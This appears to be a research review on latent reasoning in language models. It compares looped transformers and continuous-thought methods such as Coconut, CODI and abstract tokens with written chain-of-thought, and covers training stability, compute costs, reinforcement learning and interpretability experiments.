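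However, the extra loops added little even when training was stable. The redesigned model with nine loops scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than a simpler three-loop model that received its input again on each loop. The redesigned model did worse with twelve loops than with nine. Fu and colleagues report that their redesign improved accuracy by 14.9% at six loops, but they compare it with the plain model, which was already deteriorating.

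Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had less trouble training looped models in *DeepLoop*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 12 and 24 layers on 50 billion tokens, and their looped baseline kept improving up to seven loops, the most they tried. Their own version gives more weight to the existing hidden state and starts with smaller contributions from each layer. The size of these changes depends on an exponent $p$. With 24 layers and seven loops, this version reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline, 2.528 against 2.556.

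Training sometimes failed when this damping was weaker. Short runs of the 12-layer model with three loops used five random starting points for each value of $p$. At 0.30, none of the five learned more than how common each token is. Three succeeded at 0.50, the value the paper recommends, and all five succeeded at both 0.55 and 0.60. Some of the failed runs might have recovered with more training, since the short runs stopped after about 90 minutes and the full-length runs at 0.50 succeeded. Stronger damping also slowed learning. Among the runs that worked, the average loss after 2,000 updates was 3.70 at 0.45 and 3.80 at 0.60.

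| Study | Model | Where the unmodified loop failed | Most loops with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 127 million parameters | 12 loops | 12 |
| Fu and colleagues | 318 million parameters | 9 loops | 12 |
| Prairie and colleagues | 140 million parameters | Average of 8 loops | Average of 12 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 and 24 layers | No failure up to 7 loops | 7 |

These results show no fixed number of loops at which training breaks down. The teams used different normalisation and different amounts of data, and even within Fu's study, one variant collapsed with six loops but trained normally with nine. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) used up to 32 loops in models of 70 and 100 million parameters, although some of its runs were unstable.

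The fixes add little to the work of training, and they succeed within the ranges the teams tested, so instability looks like an engineering problem that developers can manage. But those ranges are narrow. The largest model that Prairie's team trained had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and averaged eight loops. For the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige model, the developers found that going beyond two passes brought small gains while making training slower and less stable. All of these experiments also concern looping, and a chain of 1,000 continuous thoughts would be far longer than anything these teams trained.

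### The limit on training time

Even a stable model takes longer to train if each forward pass is deeper. More chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but they can't start a layer before the previous one has finished. *13 Arguments* says that training runs rarely exceed six months, because developers want to use the latest chips and methods. If each update takes ten seconds, a 180-day run allows about 1.56 million updates. If looping increases the time per update to 40 seconds, the same run allows about 390,000.

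Developers can compensate by putting more text into each update. An update averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and a larger batch gives a more accurate average. With four times as much text in each batch, the slower model would see the same amount of data in the same six months. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, the average is already accurate enough that adding examples barely improves the update, and the model still needs about as many updates as before. Developers then have to accept a longer run, less effective use of the data, or a shallower model.

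In the small-scale DeepLoop experiments, going from one loop to seven increased the training time of the 12-layer model from 9 hours to 50, and that of the 24-layer model from 12 hours to 77. Most of the increase is probably extra arithmetic that more chips could share, so these figures reflect total compute more than the minimum training time. By that measure, looping did worse than adding layers. The 12-layer model with seven loops reached a loss of 2.75 in about 200 GPU-hours, while the 24-layer model without looping reached a lower loss of 2.63 in 95, although it has more parameters to store.

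A model that makes a deeper pass may still partly make up for the extra compute by learning more from each example. In those experiments, every increase in the number of loops lowered the loss on the same 50 billion tokens. This would matter most to a developer who is running out of data. Fu and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of public human-written text grows by about 10% a year, while developers' training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

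### Does reinforcement learning remove the disadvantage?

Supporters of latent reasoning can reply that pretraining is becoming a smaller part of training. In reinforcement learning, a text model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, so it loses much of its advantage in parallelism. A continuous thought takes one forward pass, just as a token does, so attempts that use continuous thoughts needn't be slower to generate.

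How much this matters depends on how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training. *13 Arguments* says that until recently companies used about 100 times as much for pretraining, but that xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts for that model. This inference concerns one model and is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what leading companies do now.

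Suppose a latent design triples the compute needed for pretraining and leaves the compute for reinforcement learning unchanged. If pretraining originally takes 100 times as much compute as reinforcement learning, the total almost triples. If they take equal amounts, it doubles. The increase falls to 20% only when reinforcement learning takes nine-tenths of the original compute. The trend that *13 Arguments* describes would therefore reduce the disadvantage of latent designs, but it would still be large at an equal split.

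Reinforcement learning on text is also only partly sequential. The model writes an attempt one token at a time, but the tokens are then fixed, so the computer can process them all in parallel to calculate the update. With a deterministic latent chain, it has to work back through the thoughts in order. The methods that add random noise to each vector make attempts differ, and they also let the update run in parallel, because the computer can record the noisy vectors and use them as inputs, just as it uses recorded tokens.

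This argument applies much better to continuous thoughts than to looping. Looped models already avoid most of the parallelism trade-off in pretraining, and they are at a disadvantage in reinforcement learning because each token takes longer to generate. They make up for this only if they need far fewer tokens or produce better attempts. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* speculates that OpenAI's reported use of looping may mean that reinforcement learning now takes enough compute to make recurrence worthwhile. That would be a more natural explanation if OpenAI had adopted continuous thoughts.

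The way to get continuous thoughts with the least compute would be to pretrain an ordinary transformer and start feeding its vectors back into it only during reinforcement learning. This avoids recurrent pretraining, but the model then has to learn to use its vectors from much less training signal. Pretraining gives a model a correct answer for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives it one reward for a whole attempt. If the first vectors it tries never lead to a correct answer, it can't learn anything from that reward.

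## How much does text reasoning owe to human-written text?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. A text model can already write some reasoning after pretraining, because it has learned to predict textbooks, proofs and forum answers, which contain a great deal of worked reasoning. A model that has just begun to reason in vectors has little for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Text reasoning may therefore owe much of its success to the supply of human examples, regardless of how well tokens suit reasoning.

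### Why text may be a local optimum

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* credits James Chua with the argument that natural language is a strong local optimum for models to think in. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, even though a very different solution might be better. If a developer replaces a few written steps with vectors, the model probably gets worse at first, because it has practised written steps throughout pretraining but has never practised the vector steps.

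Human text and text generated by other models spell out reasoning in words, so pretraining favours models that do the same. No comparable collection of hidden-state reasoning exists. Developers could retrain a text model to use vectors, but the retraining might take more compute than it saves when the model answers questions. The essay adds that any useful model has to produce essays, emails and code, so it must translate internal concepts that are far from human ones and gains less from keeping hidden those that are close. This point seems weaker to me, because the model has to translate only its answer, while any saving from vectors applies to every step before it.

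The essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A model trained by gradient descent might learn good sequential reasoning directly in its weights more easily than it learns to write tokens that serve as steps, since there are far more ways to combine steps in weights than in text. But this assumes that one forward pass can represent all the steps, which is difficult for long problems.

Human writing is also an incomplete record of human thinking. The essay quotes Albert Einstein, who reported that words seemed to play no role in his thought and that he worked with signs and images. Published mathematics usually leaves out the failed attempts. A model trained on such text may learn the style of finished arguments without the habits that produced them.

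### Which habits reinforcement learning needs

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested which of these habits matter. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

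Before the training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. To test whether this explained the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so it had learned the behaviours rather than the answers.

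In another test, the team filled the example chains with placeholder tokens, keeping the length the same. Llama then stayed at about 30% to 35%. Extra forward passes didn't help a model that had no useful way to use them. This is evidence that more hidden computation isn't enough by itself, but the test doesn't show how vectors would do, since a continuous thought, unlike a placeholder, can pass a result back to the bottom layers.

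The team also taught Llama the four behaviours through further pretraining. They searched 200,000 mathematical documents from the web and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They then selected documents that contained the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of mathematics without the behaviours improved little.

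Teaching the necessary habits therefore took little data, since 8.3 million tokens is tiny by pretraining standards. That was enough because Llama had already learned English and arithmetic, and because the researchers could describe the habits they wanted and have another model write examples. Nobody knows how to write an example of backtracking in hidden states. A comment on *13 Arguments* proposes going further with text: a model could insert a remark into its own chain, such as a note that it has made a mistake, continue from there, and learn from the edited chain if the answer improves. A latent reasoner might eventually learn to inspect its own vectors similarly, but it would first have to learn to read them.

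### Does reinforcement learning mostly reuse old abilities?

If reinforcement learning mainly selects from what the base model can already do, a latent reasoner needs a good starting point even more. The usual test of this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts ($1 - 0.98^{128}$). Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but by this measure it adds hardly any new ability.

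Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

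A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem might guess the right number. The team therefore read the solutions to elementary problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The results were much the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

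They also found, in a check of only two competition problems, that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could already have produced them. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, however, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts. The written examples therefore extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

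Two later papers support this account. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way to get better answers from a base model by using more computation per answer. With this method and no further training, the base model nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning on the kinds of task they were trained on, and sometimes did better on other kinds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 elementary problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could still solve each problem within 64 attempts, and it succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts.

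### When training goes beyond the base model

However, reinforcement learning can teach some things that the base model cannot do at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based a set of puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming notation and new kinds of puzzle for it, so neither could have been in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in 128 attempts.

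Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which brought the rate of complete solutions slightly above zero. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps. Then its accuracy rose suddenly, and by the end it could solve every test problem in the family.

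This disproves the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. It also offers some hope for latent reasoning, since a model that starts with no successes can learn to succeed if the reward distinguishes bad attempts from slightly better ones. But this model could already write programs that passed some of the tests, presumably because pretraining had taught it to program. A model with untrained vectors might lack even that partial ability.

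Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why the starting point matters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so a problem has no effect on the weights if every attempt at it fails. The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though they could teach it the most.

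Their remedy was to add a small number of written solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

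*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these results. It used artificial problems and controlled everything the models saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were hard but within reach. Longer training can also help. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy rose to 40.8% over another 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off at 30.0%.

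The dispute is therefore mostly about how far reinforcement learning can go from a given starting point. Both sides agree that it needs some successful or partly successful attempts to learn from. Text models get these attempts from pretraining, and a few dozen written solutions can supply more when those run out.

### Why one step at a time is easier to learn

Written examples also help because they show the intermediate steps. The benefit is easy to calculate for parity. Suppose each example is a row of 50 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones among ten particular bits is odd. The training data includes the rows and labels but doesn't identify the ten bits, which could be any of about 10.3 billion possible sets.

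A guess that includes nine of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance, because its parity matches the correct parity on exactly half of all rows. Gradient descent improves a model by following small gains in accuracy, and here there are almost none.

To see how small the signal is, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label for a chosen set of bits $S$ is their product, $\chi_S(x)$. If training minimises squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is the average of $\chi_S(x)\,g(x)$, up to a constant factor, where $g(x)$ is the rate at which the model's output on row $x$ changes with a given weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so Bessel's inequality gives

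$$\sum_S \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\, g(x)\right]\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}\left[g(x)^2\right].$$

The sum has one term for each of the 10.3 billion choices, so the average term is at most a 10.3-billionth of the right-hand side. Taking the square root shows that the useful signal is typically at most about 1/100,000 of the size of $g$. Distinguishing it from random variation between rows would take on the order of ten billion examples.

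The examples contain plenty of information, since a program that uses linear algebra can usually find the ten bits from about 60 rows. Only methods such as gradient descent need an enormous number of examples here.

Now suppose each example also includes a chain of thought, which gives the parity of the first two chosen bits and then includes one more bit at each step. Each of the nine steps is the parity of just two bits. Even at the last step, the model has only 1,653 possible pairs to choose from, formed from the 50 input bits and eight earlier results. The same inequality now allows a signal of about 1/40 instead of 1/100,000. The nine steps together involve fewer than 13,000 pairs. The model can also learn all nine steps at once, because the text supplies the correct earlier results.

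Parity is an extreme case, since in most reasoning a partly correct method usually gets some answers right. The benefit also comes from having a correct target for each step, not from using words. A developer could train a latent model the same way by requiring each hidden state to encode the running parity, but would need the correct value at every step. Human text supplies correct intermediate steps for a huge range of problems.

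### What latent reasoning has to borrow from text

Chen and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors on elementary mathematics problems. Two latent designs trained only on final answers scored 9.8% and 18.3%. The same model scored 18.7% with no reasoning and 43.1% with written reasoning. The gradient was much stronger at the first of the six latent steps than at the others.

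Replacing written steps gradually, as Coconut does, raised accuracy to 31.2%. Adding latent steps one at a time without the written ones left accuracy at 18.7%. The gain depended on the written steps because each vector had to help predict the text that came next.

The team then added a second network to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vectors. With two vectors per step, accuracy rose to 39.1%. Forcing each vector to match the average embedding of the words in its step lowered accuracy to 23.2%. The vectors apparently need to contain the content of the written step, but they can encode it differently from word embeddings.

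Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how much of the written reasoning the vectors preserve. They trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from each finished model's hidden states, and the models whose steps it recovered best were also the most accurate. This comparison is not fully independent, because the best model had been trained on nearly the same reconstruction task. The comparison also covers only a small model from 2019. Still, every latent design that clearly beat answering directly had learned from written steps, and none surpassed written reasoning. Even when the team replaced every token with its own vector, accuracy only approached that of text. A model that learns to imitate written reasoning in vectors has no obvious way to surpass that reasoning unless later training improves it further.

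### Is reasoning text drifting away from human writing?

If models gradually abandon ordinary prose as reinforcement learning continues, the pretrained prior may matter only at the start. Gandhi and colleagues saw a small change of this kind in Qwen. Early in training, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning without first being trained on example solutions, mixed several languages in its chains of thought and still performed well. *13 Arguments* treats drift from natural language towards "alien dialects" as a continuing concern for models that reason in text.

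These examples show that good reasoning doesn't have to be good prose. They are weaker evidence that models can reason without the prior they learned from human text. Qwen dropped its comments but kept ordinary arithmetic, and a chain that mixes languages still uses words whose meanings the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most of a model's points of uncertainty unchanged, which also suggests limited drift from that prior. A model that gave words new meanings and reasoned better as a result would be stronger evidence.

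Extensive drift away from human-written text would show that training can leave it more easily than the phrase "local optimum" implies. Reinforcement learning could then move a model towards a denser code within its existing vocabulary, with no change of architecture. Even so, the drift would not show that the prior from human text was unnecessary, because the model would have started from that text and changed it gradually.

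### Reasoning in invented tokens

Continuous thoughts carry more information than text but have no meaning from pretraining. When a latent model does worse than a text model, it is therefore hard to tell whether the missing prior outweighed the extra bandwidth. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) helps to separate these effects. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, replaces written reasoning with up to 128 tokens from a new vocabulary of 64 symbols. The symbols start with random embeddings, so they initially mean nothing to the model.

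Each abstract token is one of 64 symbols, so it carries at most 6 bits, compared with about 17 for an ordinary token. A full chain carries at most 768 bits. Abstract tokens therefore have less bandwidth than vectors, and they also lack the prior that a model learns from human-written text. They are still tokens, so the model can sample them and learn from the samples with ordinary reinforcement learning.

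The researchers began with a warm-up that taught the model to use the symbols. Each training example contained a question, a written chain of thought, a string of abstract tokens and an answer. The abstract tokens could attend to the written chain, but the answer could attend only to the question and the abstract tokens, so information from the written chain could reach the answer only through the abstract tokens. In the next phase, the researchers removed the written chain and the model learned to produce the abstract tokens from the question alone. They repeated both phases three times, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's choice of symbols. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The token counts include the answer.

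| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

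Reinforcement learning alone did not make the abstract tokens useful. The model scored slightly below its starting point, as we would expect if success depends on a prior. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge that much more training might have the same effect as the warm-up, but a million attempts were not enough. With the warm-up, the model scored within two points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth as many tokens.

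The result suggests that a model doesn't need words while it reasons, provided it has learned from words beforehand. It also weakens the bandwidth argument, because a channel narrower than ordinary text was nearly as good on this test. Only the route from the top of the model back to the bottom was narrow, though, since the later layers of each position could still read the cache. Performance improved as the number of symbols rose from 1 to about 64, then levelled off or fell slightly up to 512, so allowing up to 9 bits per token brought no further benefit. That may be because the model had too little practice with the rarer symbols, many of which it hardly used.

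It is less clear how much reasoning the abstract tokens do. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 85.8%, and the paper doesn't report what reinforcement learning would have added to that model. Some of the final 90.8% may therefore come from better answers rather than from the tokens before them. The model does depend on the tokens to some extent, since shuffling them lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and keeping only the first 32 lowered it by 6.0. But disrupting an input that a model was trained with can lower its accuracy even if the model could have learned to work without that input.

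Results on harder problems leave further doubt about whether abstract tokens can replace written reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the model scored 24.4% with abstract tokens and 25.6% with written reasoning. But the abstract version used 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 were abstract. The other 3,300 or so were ordinary text in the response, where the model could work through the problem in words. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, provides better evidence that short abstract chains can be enough, because the abstract version used only 174 tokens in total and scored 50.5%, compared with 51.5% for written reasoning. In all these tests, the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so they did not compare abstract tokens with the model's full-length reasoning.

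### Does looping keep the advantage of text?

Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that a recurrent model can learn from the same text as any other model. This pretraining would be very slow for models that carry a hidden state between positions, but looped transformers mostly avoid that problem. A looped model predicts every word of its pretraining text, learns the same habits of written reasoning, and can still write its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning can then build on those habits, as it does in an ordinary model.

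The loops can even learn from human text to work out steps that the text leaves out, which written steps can't teach them. When a page states that 17 × 24 is 408 without showing the working, a model can predict "408" only if it has memorised the product or can work it out internally. Training on such text therefore reinforces hidden computation, and a model with more depth per token can fill larger gaps.

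The parity calculation suggests that looped models may learn poorly when the text skips many steps, though this depends on the problem. Addition is easier to learn this way than parity, because getting only some of the numbers or digits right already improves the model's predictions. That may be why the looped model from Saunshi's team could learn to add 32 numbers from the totals alone.

The argument from human text therefore applies mainly to continuous thoughts and is only a weak objection to looping as an addition to written reasoning. It would also apply to looping if developers wanted the loops to replace the written chain. The model would then have to check its work, backtrack and set subgoals in its hidden states, and human text contains no examples of that.

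## How have models that feed back hidden states performed against text reasoning?

Most experiments on this question build on Coconut, which Hao's team published in December 2024. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and replaced its written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts in stages, until it used only continuous thoughts between the question and the answer. They didn't train these vectors to match any target, only to make the text that followed easier to predict.

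Coconut scored about nine points below written reasoning on GSM8K and about 20 points above it on ProsQA. A ProsQA question lists facts in invented words, such as "every zumpus is a timpus", and then asks, for example, whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. To answer, the model has to find the chain of facts that leads from Eva to one of the two. Later experiments reproduced the scores, which seem to show that words suit arithmetic and vectors suit search, but cast doubt on the claim about search.

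Part of the deficit in arithmetic came from the training recipe. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that by the end of training, Coconut forgot what it had learned in earlier stages. When given fewer latent thoughts than usual, it should have written out the remaining steps, but it often skipped them and gave an answer. Keeping examples from earlier stages in the training data raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1% with GPT-2, and from 37.0% to 39.7% with the larger Llama-3.2-1B. But the details of the mixture seem to matter. When Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, drew examples from other stages 30% of the time, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 30.8%.

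### CODI and closer supervision

CODI, a method from 2025, does without the stages. It trains one model in two roles at once. As the teacher, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. As the student, it answers the same question after a fixed number of continuous thoughts. Training also pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's at the same point. In outline, the quantity that training minimises is

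$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \lambda \lVert h_{\text{teacher}} - h_{\text{student}} \rVert_1,$$

where the first two terms measure errors in the predicted text, the last adds up the differences between the two hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The last term changes only the student. If the written reasoning leaves the teacher ready to answer 408, the student has to reach a similar state without writing anything. This technique is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own behaviour in another mode.

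Cui and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with two methods that supervise the vectors more closely. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to recover each written step from the corresponding vector. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens, five in these experiments.

| Method | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
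| Written reasoning | 43.6% | 61.7% | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 37.0% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 43.6% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2% | 56.0% | 80.6% | 100.0% |
| CoLaR | 18.4% | 25.2% | 77.5% | 98.2% |

CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2, even though it writes no intermediate steps. With the larger model, Llama, it was six points behind, and every other latent method also fell further behind text on GSM8K than it had with GPT-2. If latent reasoning gained more from scale than text does, the gap should have narrowed. But two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the training also differed. All of GPT-2's weights were updated, while Llama was trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. That may handicap a method that has to teach the model a new kind of input.

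Closer supervision did not reliably help either. SIM-CoT scored about the same as CODI, and CoLaR did much worse. CoLaR's averages discard word order, so "12 minus 5" and "5 minus 12" would have the same target if it averaged plain word embeddings. Chen and colleagues also got poor results when they forced vectors to match an average of embeddings.

*MUX* (2026) describes a way to keep the order of the words. Each continuous token is a weighted sum of the word embeddings in a span of written reasoning, with weights that shrink from one position to the next. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the span is "add, add, subtract". The sum contains 1.5 times the embedding of "add" and 0.25 times that of "subtract". Only the first two positions can add up to 1.5, so a decoder that can separate the embeddings can recover the whole span. An ordinary average would only show that two-thirds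 of the words were "add". Unlike the multiplexed tokens described earlier, which combine alternatives for the same position, these tokens combine consecutive words.

Across 16 settings with two language models, *MUX* matched or outperformed other strong methods that reason in vectors, and it did best when the original written reasoning was wordy. This supports the idea that vectors can save the tokens a model spends on phrasing. But the comparison was with other latent methods, so it doesn't show that *MUX* is more accurate than reasoning in text. *MUX* is also trained to match written reasoning, so it learns an efficient copy of that reasoning.

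### Do the vectors do the searching?

The best evidence that continuous thoughts can beat written ones came from results on ProsQA. The simplest way to test whether the thoughts are responsible is to remove them. When Cui and colleagues did this, the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT on ProsQA barely changed, but CoLaR's fell to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Aswal and colleagues made the result easier to interpret by training a control GPT-2 through the same stages as Coconut, but with learned placeholder tokens in place of the continuous thoughts. The placeholders are the same for every question, so the control feeds no hidden state back.

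| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On ProsQA, the control did almost as well as Coconut, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Feeding back vectors therefore explains little of Coconut's 19-point lead over text. The lead most likely came from the staged training, which Coconut and the control share and CODI lacks. As this training removes the written steps, GPT-2 has to learn to find the answer in a single pass through its 12 layers, and the problems seem small enough for that. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a modestly deep transformer can search a network of links without a chain of thought.

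It is less clear why the text model did so badly. A plausible reason is that it must choose the next fact before working out whether that fact leads to the answer, and its training examples show only the correct path, so it never learns to backtrack from a wrong choice. Current reasoning models backtrack routinely, so a text model that could do the same would be a fairer comparison.

The same experiments weaken another argument that Coconut searches in its vectors. Hao's team had stopped Coconut after each thought and measured how likely it was to name each candidate next. The probability was spread over several candidates at first and then concentrated on those that led to the target, which the team compared to breadth-first search, where all paths are explored one step at a time. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control, which feeds nothing back, and the pattern reversed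 when they kept the feedback but changed the training stages. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that feedback produces the search. A model may still be able to hold several paths in one vector, as the theorem says, but these experiments on GPT-2 don't show that this happens.

Cui and colleagues also looked for parallel paths in arithmetic. They had their improved Coconut take some steps in vectors, then finish in text 100 times with random sampling, and counted the different results. For comparison, a text model wrote the same number of steps without randomness before it began to sample. After one step, the latent model produced about 19 different next steps on average, and the text model about four. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 82% of problems for the latent model and 62% for the text model, but the most common answer was right on 44% for both. After five steps, the most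 common answer was right on 39% of problems for the latent model and 44% for the text model.

The comparison favours the latent model on variety because the text model starts from five fixed written steps, which complete most GSM8K solutions and leave almost nothing to sample. A text model that sampled from its first word would also produce more varied answers. The latent model's variety may partly reflect uncertainty about the answer. After five latent steps, it gave about 16 different answers per problem, and a set that wide will sometimes include the right number. True breadth-first search would widen as it went deeper, but the number of different final answers fell from 28 to 16 as the latent steps increased.

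### Where the vectors matter

The latent thoughts clearly help in arithmetic. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. With its thoughts in place, Coconut also beat the placeholder control by nine points, so feeding back vectors was useful in itself. Coconut still did worse than text reasoning on GSM8K, though, and the task on which it outperformed text was one it could do without its thoughts.

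Removing something can be misleading, because a network may have a second way to get the answer. The team therefore also used activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. If the copied states matter, the second run should move towards the first answer. They measured this as

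$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and those of the first run. If copying cuts the difference from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restored the first answer.

On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect, while copying the states at the question's words had a large one. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts at once had the largest effect of any group of positions for both Coconut and CODI, even though the states at the question's words still belonged to the other problem. Copying one thought at a time did little. Aswal and colleagues also found that a few directions within each vector account for most of its influence. A model that uses only a few of the available directions sends far less information than the vector could carry.

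This kind of evidence is stronger than reading words out of the vectors. Earlier work had multiplied CODI's thoughts by the vocabulary matrix and found the intermediate results of calculations, which suggested that CODI used the thoughts as a scratchpad. But the placeholder control contained such results more often than CODI did, and it was much worse at arithmetic.

The other common intervention, adding random noise to the model's vectors, is harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues added noise about 100 times as large as the vectors just before the model answered. On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 still scored 89%, while the text model's accuracy fell to zero with noise added to its last reasoning token. They conclude that latent models rely on shortcuts and text models don't. But guessing gives 50% on a question with two options, so a score of zero means that the noise stopped the text model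 from giving a usable answer. The score is therefore little evidence of how much the model had relied on its written steps.

### Can the thoughts carry out a long calculation?

The argument from serial depth is about calculations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on this kind of calculation. The model receives a list of numbers and keeps a running value. At each step it multiplies the value by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the value starts at 7 and the next numbers are 12 and 3, the first step gives 85, which leaves 35, and the second gives 106, which leaves 6. They trained a small transformer with three layers and six continuous thoughts, and looked inside it for the intermediate value, which is 35 in this example.

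On two-step problems, the thoughts held the intermediate value. The vocabulary matrix recovered it from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from reading the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The answer position read the final number directly from the question and combined it with the stored value.

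The team used patching to find when the model computed the intermediate value. They changed the second number in the question, which made the answer wrong, and then copied in states from the correct run. Copying the state at the marker that opens the latent phase restored every answer. Copying the state at the first thought restored about 80% of answers and at the second about 70%, while copying at later thoughts restored none. The marker comes before the model has fed back any hidden state, so an ordinary forward pass had already produced the intermediate value, and the thoughts mostly kept it available.

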